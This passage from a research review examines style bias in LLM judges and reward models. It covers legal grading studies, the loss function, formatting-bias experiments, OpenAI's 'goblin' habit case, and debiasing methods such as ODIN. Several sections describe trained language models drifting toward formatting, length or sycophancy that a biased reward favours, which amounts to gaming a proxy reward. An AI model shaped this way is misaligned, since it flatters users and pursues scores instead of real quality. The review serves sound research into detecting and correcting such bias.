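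The study compares two sets of marks and doesn't test the effect of style. It didn't give GPT-4o the same legal reasoning in both polished and clumsy prose, or a correct judgment to compare with the failed ones. It used one case, one draft per model and one LLM judge from 2024. The committee also knew that the drafts came from AI, which may have made it stricter, although its members denied this.

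LLM judges have done better on other legal texts. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, the LLM judge's marks averaged within 0.01 points of those from blind human reviewers. Agreement was lowest on presentation and form, whereas in Poland the two sets of marks were closest on language. In line with the Polish results, however, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert when grading solutions written by people, but failed it when grading solutions written by language models.

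Some evidence suggests that legal content also affects LLM judges' decisions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models argued cases before LLM judges. In all eight match-ups, a model won slightly more often when it received the arguments from the original case.

### How firmly each field fixes substance

Code can be judged against a firmer standard than research ideas or legal writing, because tests can check whether it works. A judge of correctness should treat two programs that behave identically the same way, whatever their style. Tests can be incomplete, though, and the code-review study audited its benchmark's labels before relying on them. Developers also want more than correctness. Names that don't affect whether a program works may matter a great deal to the person who has to maintain it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*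 (2026) found that LLM judges gave less weight than developers to clear, explicit code when they assessed completions and edits.

Whether a cited article exists is a matter of fact, but a legal case may have more than one defensible solution. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were on average 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale. That is 36% of the scale, compared with gaps of 51% to 77% between GPT-4o and the Polish committee. The exams differ, but ordinary disagreement between graders seems unlikely to explain gaps that large.

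Clear grading rules can narrow the disagreement. Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 LLM judges mark 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. They all gave similar marks to the 10 answers that the official rules fully covered. On the other five, the examiners split two to one. Most of the LLM judges agreed with the majority, and none consistently matched the third examiner, whose reading the rules also allowed. An experiment on style bias in legal grading would be most informative on questions that the rules settle, because a different reading of the law couldn't explain a change in the mark.

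Research ideas have the weakest standard for checking a judge's scores, because nobody knows how good an untested idea is. Ji and colleagues addressed this by damaging some ideas and enriching others. Their method establishes that one version of an idea is better than another, but not which of two different ideas deserves funding, so a judge could spot every planted flaw and still pick ideas that fail in the laboratory. Past acceptance decisions offer a partial check. In the peer-review study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored closest to the human reviewers, gave an accepted paper a higher score than a rejected one about 71% of the time. But human reviewers made those decisions, and they may also have preferred confidently written papers.

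## Reward models: how a style preference is learned and passed on

Style bias can distort a judge's rankings and, in a reward model, change how other models write. For example, people or LLM judges can favor lists when they label pairs of answers. That preference can grow stronger when a reward model learns from the labels, and again when a developer trains a language model using the reward model's scores.

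### How a list earns points

A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a number instead of text. For each labelled pair, training tries to lower

loss = −log(logistic(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)).

As in the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic function converts the gap between two scores into a prediction of how often people would prefer the first answer. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Any feature of the text that helps the model raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's lowers the loss, whether or not anyone cared about that feature.

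Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and people always choose the correct one. The correct answers mostly come from better models, which also happen to write more lists.

| Which answer has a list | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 60 |
| Only the wrong one | 20 |
| Both or neither | 20 |

Now suppose the reward model's score can't depend on correctness and can only include w points for a list. Among the 80 pairs where one answer has a list, that answer won 60 times, or 75%. The loss is lowest when logistic(w) is also 75%, which makes w = log(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1. A list therefore earns about 1.1 points, although nobody in the example chose an answer for its list.

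A more knowledgeable reward model might have the same problem. Suppose it could check the facts in half of the pairs, and both halves had the same mix of lists. A large reward for correctness would explain the choices in the half it could check. In the other half, a list would still be the best clue available, so the model would still give a list about 1.1 points.

The next step, choosing answers by their scores, can make the preference stronger. If two answers differ only in layout and the list scores 1.1 points higher, the reward model predicts that 75% of people would prefer the list. But a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the list every time.

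### Which formats reward models favour

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested several judges and reward models on pairs of answers that differed in one feature. They made each pair by removing the feature from an answer that contained it, and used 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the share of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

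| Model | Type | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted LLM | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | LLM trained to judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX 8B | Reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias 8B | Reward model | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM 8B | Reward model | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |

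All five of these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, favoured bold type. This fits the JudgeBiasBench result that formatting was the most damaging feature of the writing for six of seven reward models. Their preferences on emojis differed. Zhang and colleagues say that FsfairX is biased towards every feature except emojis and exclamation marks, but the model chose the version without emojis 85% of the time. They treat 50% as unbiased, so this is a strong bias against emojis.

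The preference for links is the hardest to call a bias, because removing a link can remove information, while removing bold formatting leaves the claim unchanged.

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that another team trained further to remove several known biases, but formatting bias was not among them. It has a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists.

### A few hundred biased pairs

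Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and removed the pairs that contained the format they were studying. They added back a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in that format and the formatted one was labeled better. They then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B.

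| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. So few were enough partly because the format was the only difference within each added pair, so rewarding it was the only way to lower the loss. The researchers had also removed all other examples of the format, so nothing in the data contradicted the added pairs. In a dataset where bold answers often lost, 500 pairs would probably have had less effect.

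Ordinary data can produce the same bias without any added pairs. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without removing the formatted answers, it scored the answer with bold type higher in 89.0% of the test pairs and the answer with a list higher in 92.5%.

### What the trained model writes

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a language model write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score. If the reward model favours lists, half of the drafts contain one, and the drafts are otherwise equally good, the highest-scoring of four drafts will contain a list 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of the time. Real drafts differ in other ways too, so the effect is smaller. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards lists and bold type, and found that as the number of drafts increased, the share of answers with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4% and the share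 with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%.

Training changes the language model itself. In reinforcement learning, the usual goal is to maximize

average score − β × distance from the original model,

where the distance measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers have changed, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages large changes of any kind, but it doesn't favour a better explanation over an extra list. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can usually change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

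They tested this by training a version of Llama 3 8B that used very little bold type. They used the reward model biased towards both formats and compared three training methods. In offline direct preference optimization (DPO), the original model writes five answers to each question, the reward model picks the best and worst, and training makes the best more likely relative to the worst. Iterative DPO does this in three rounds, each time with answers from the updated model. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the reward model also scores new answers as training proceeds.

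| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

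The two methods that kept scoring new answers increased bold type far more than offline DPO did. Once a model uses bold type more often, the reward model can in the next round favour more answers that contain it.

The added pairs may not have been necessary, though. Another team had trained the same starting model by iterative DPO, using a reward model trained without these pairs. The resulting model used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model in the table.

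Iterative DPO more than tripled the AlpacaEval win rate but barely changed scores on harder maths and code. AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for formatting, so part of the gain may come from the GPT-4 judge's preference for bold type and lists. The model may also have become more helpful in ways that maths and code tests don't measure.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in a commercial product. OpenAI had trained its models to offer a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, the reward signal for this personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

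During training, the habit spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and thinks that models had been learning the habit from earlier models' answers. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with that personality.

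### Flattery, fluff and fog

These experiments don't establish whether reward models favor a feature more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

The researchers used the rewrite-twice method from *RATE*. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote and rewrote answers to 100 questions. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preference data, scored the two rewrites, and three people judged each pair. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge.

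Two measures summarize the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model disagrees with the majority of the human judges.

The reward models' strongest preference was for structure, with a skew of 89.5%, but people liked structure about as much, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The gaps between the models and people were larger for features with a lower skew. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and people only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Comparing each skew with 50% would show a large bias towards structure and none towards jargon, even though the models differed from people more on jargon.

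Miscalibration was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. If the reward models' and people's verdicts on jargon had kept their skews but been unrelated, they would have disagreed about 48% of the time, so the models' choices on those pairs contained essentially no information about what people preferred.

Some of the rewrites changed more than style. In the published example for length, the longer answer adds that exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. It also uses more jargon. Making an answer vaguer necessarily changes what it claims. People may therefore have had good reasons for some of their choices, which makes the reward models' disagreement with them more worrying.

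To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer was structured, it had the "better" label 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it had that label 54.4% of the time. In the toy model, those shares correspond to advantages of 0.64 and 0.18 points. An advantage of 0.18 points would decide a comparison between otherwise equal answers, but the reward models chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time. The imbalance in the labels therefore can't fully explain the models' preferences.

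On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between a feature and the verdict averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. That understates the problem, because on average the reward model favored these features while people slightly disliked them.

### Training on counterexamples

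Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. A reward model could then no longer lower its loss by rewarding the feature. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

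| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. But miscalibration clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. As with Zhou and colleagues' biased training answers, the new pairs can teach a reward model to penalize the feature, which helps when people dislike it, as they did jargon. People's preference for structure was as strong as the reward models', so weakening the models' preference probably made them match people less closely.

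In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar correction but don't start from a list of features. They train a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preference, then test each reason in both directions. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that score. For the FsfairX reward model, 48% of the best version's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Even after this training, more than half of the plausible explanations were wrong or at least couldn't be confirmed by editing.

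### Judges with different tastes

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (August 2026) compares four LLM judges with people on answers to scientific questions. Three of the judges were general-purpose models, and all three had a length bias. The fourth, Skywork-Critic 70B, did not have this bias and was the only one specially trained on preferences. The study calls it a generative reward model because it writes a verdict instead of giving a score.

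The main dataset has 12,249 comparisons. A regression estimated by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer.

| Judge | Variety of sources | Number of citations | Length | Content missing from the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
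| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

("n.s." means not statistically significant.)

Skywork-Critic matched people's preferences on length but penalized extra citations almost four times as strongly as people did. Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller Skywork-Critic, which preferred bold type in 99% of pairs and emojis in 97%. If the two models share the same preferences, a judge's lack of length bias is little evidence about its other biases. It also isn't clear that preference training removed the length bias, because the study included only one judge with such training.

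On a second dataset of 169 comparisons, the result for length reversed, and the judges with a "length bias" gave length less weight than people did. People favoured longer answers by 21.4 points, the three general-purpose judges by 5.9 to 11.2, and Skywork-Critic, the furthest from human preference, by a non-significant 2.0. All of these answers came from the same two models, however, so people may have preferred one model's answers for a reason other than length.

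When the researchers told the judges to ignore length, at least 97% of the verdicts on the main dataset stayed the same. All the estimates are only correlations, though.

### ODIN: one score for quality and one for length

If a reward model tends to learn a preference for length, one remedy is to give that preference a separate place to go. Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, train a reward model with two outputs:

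total score = quality score + length score.

The ordinary loss applies to the total, so the two outputs together have to explain people's choices. A second term controls how they divide the work:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length.

This term is lowest, at −1, when the length score follows length perfectly and the quality score is unrelated to length. A third term discourages the two outputs from using the same information inside the model. After training, the developer discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score.

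Suppose people preferred the long answer in this invented pair.

| Answer | Quality score | Length score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Short | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The total score agrees with the label, so the ordinary loss is low. But the long answer has the higher total only because of its length score, and once the developer discards that score, the short answer ranks higher.

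Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained ODIN on about 22,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. In the test pairs, people preferred the longer answer 66% of the time.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Agreement with people, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Agreement when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
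| Agreement when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length nearly vanished, with little loss of accuracy. But judging from the last two rows, the quality score still favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. Random mistakes would have pulled that figure below 66%, towards 50%.

This is possible because the correlation covers answers to many different questions, while a verdict compares two answers to the same question. Suppose one question has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 5 and 6, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that score 4.5 and 5.5. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, yet the longer answer wins on both questions.

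Language models trained with ODIN also did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model when GPT-4 was the judge and their answers had the same average length, provided that length was at least 210 tokens. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that most of this evidence compares each trained model with the original. The only direct comparison was with models trained under a length penalty, not with models trained on an uncorrected reward model.

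### When separating the scores fails

ODIN can only remove a feature that someone has measured. A reward model with a length output could still reward bold type or flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias can redirect training towards others.

Rare features make ODIN's correlation term unstable. When Zhang and colleagues adapted ODIN to formatting, fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold type, so many training batches had none. With one setting, the preference for bold type fell from 89.0% to 53.5%, but accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions fell from 98.3% to 81.5%. Grouping the pairs with bold type together, and skipping the correlation term for batches without any, brought accuracy back to 97.5%. Deleting every pair with bold type or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four RewardBench categories.

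A correction can also fail on new kinds of data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a length correction for reward models on answers unlike those used to develop it. For one model based on Llama 8B, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.37 to 0.44 with the correction.

The most difficult case is a feature that correlates with quality in the labels themselves. Yang, Ma and colleagues found one in EmoPrefer, a dataset for judging descriptions of people's emotions in videos (*Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation*, 2026). An annotator watches a clip and chooses the more accurate of two descriptions by different AI models, so a judge should need the video to predict that choice.

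Yang, Ma and colleagues trained a simple regression whose only inputs were the length of each video description and the model that wrote it. They compared it with 7-billion-parameter judges on 1,625 pairs, using a score similar to accuracy, where random guessing gets about 50.

| Predictor | All pairs | Pairs where people rejected the model that usually wins |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on length and author | 65.8 | 9.8 |
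| Judge that reads the descriptions | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Judge that also gets video and sound | 66.8 | 27.5 |
| Reward model with separate outputs, no correction | 61.3 | 26.6 |
| The same with correction, content score only | 50.5 | 52.9 |

The regression did about as well as the judges because some models won far more often than others, with win rates from 32% to 79%. Choosing the description from the model with the higher win rate matched the human label on 66% of pairs. The judges didn't know which model had written a description, but a simple word-count classifier could identify the model from its writing style 99.5% of the time.

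When the human label went against the usual winner, the trained judges still picked that winner in 63% to 80% of pairs. Access to the video made no detectable difference when the descriptions were similar in length.

The model in the last row of the table uses ODIN's method, with separate outputs for content, length and the author's usual win rate. Once the researchers discarded the length and win-rate outputs, the content score was no better than guessing. A version that also received video and sound scored 46.2 on all pairs and 58.4 on the pairs that went against the usual winner, so it seems to have learned to prefer the usual loser.

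This doesn't show that the annotators chose by style. Some models may win more often because they describe emotions more accurately, and their style would then be a sign of real quality. Yang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may remove such quality along with the style. In the toy dataset, people always chose the correct answer, yet lists still predicted their choices. A method that removed everything related to lists would also have removed some of the evidence about which answers were correct.

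Better data could separate the two. Yang, Ma and colleagues recommend balancing the dataset so that, for any two models, each wins half of the pairs between them. Recognizing which model wrote a description would then not help predict the winner, and a judge or reward model could beat guessing only by finding some other difference between the descriptions. They also recommend matching the lengths, using several annotators per pair and reporting separate results for the pairs in which the usual winner loses.
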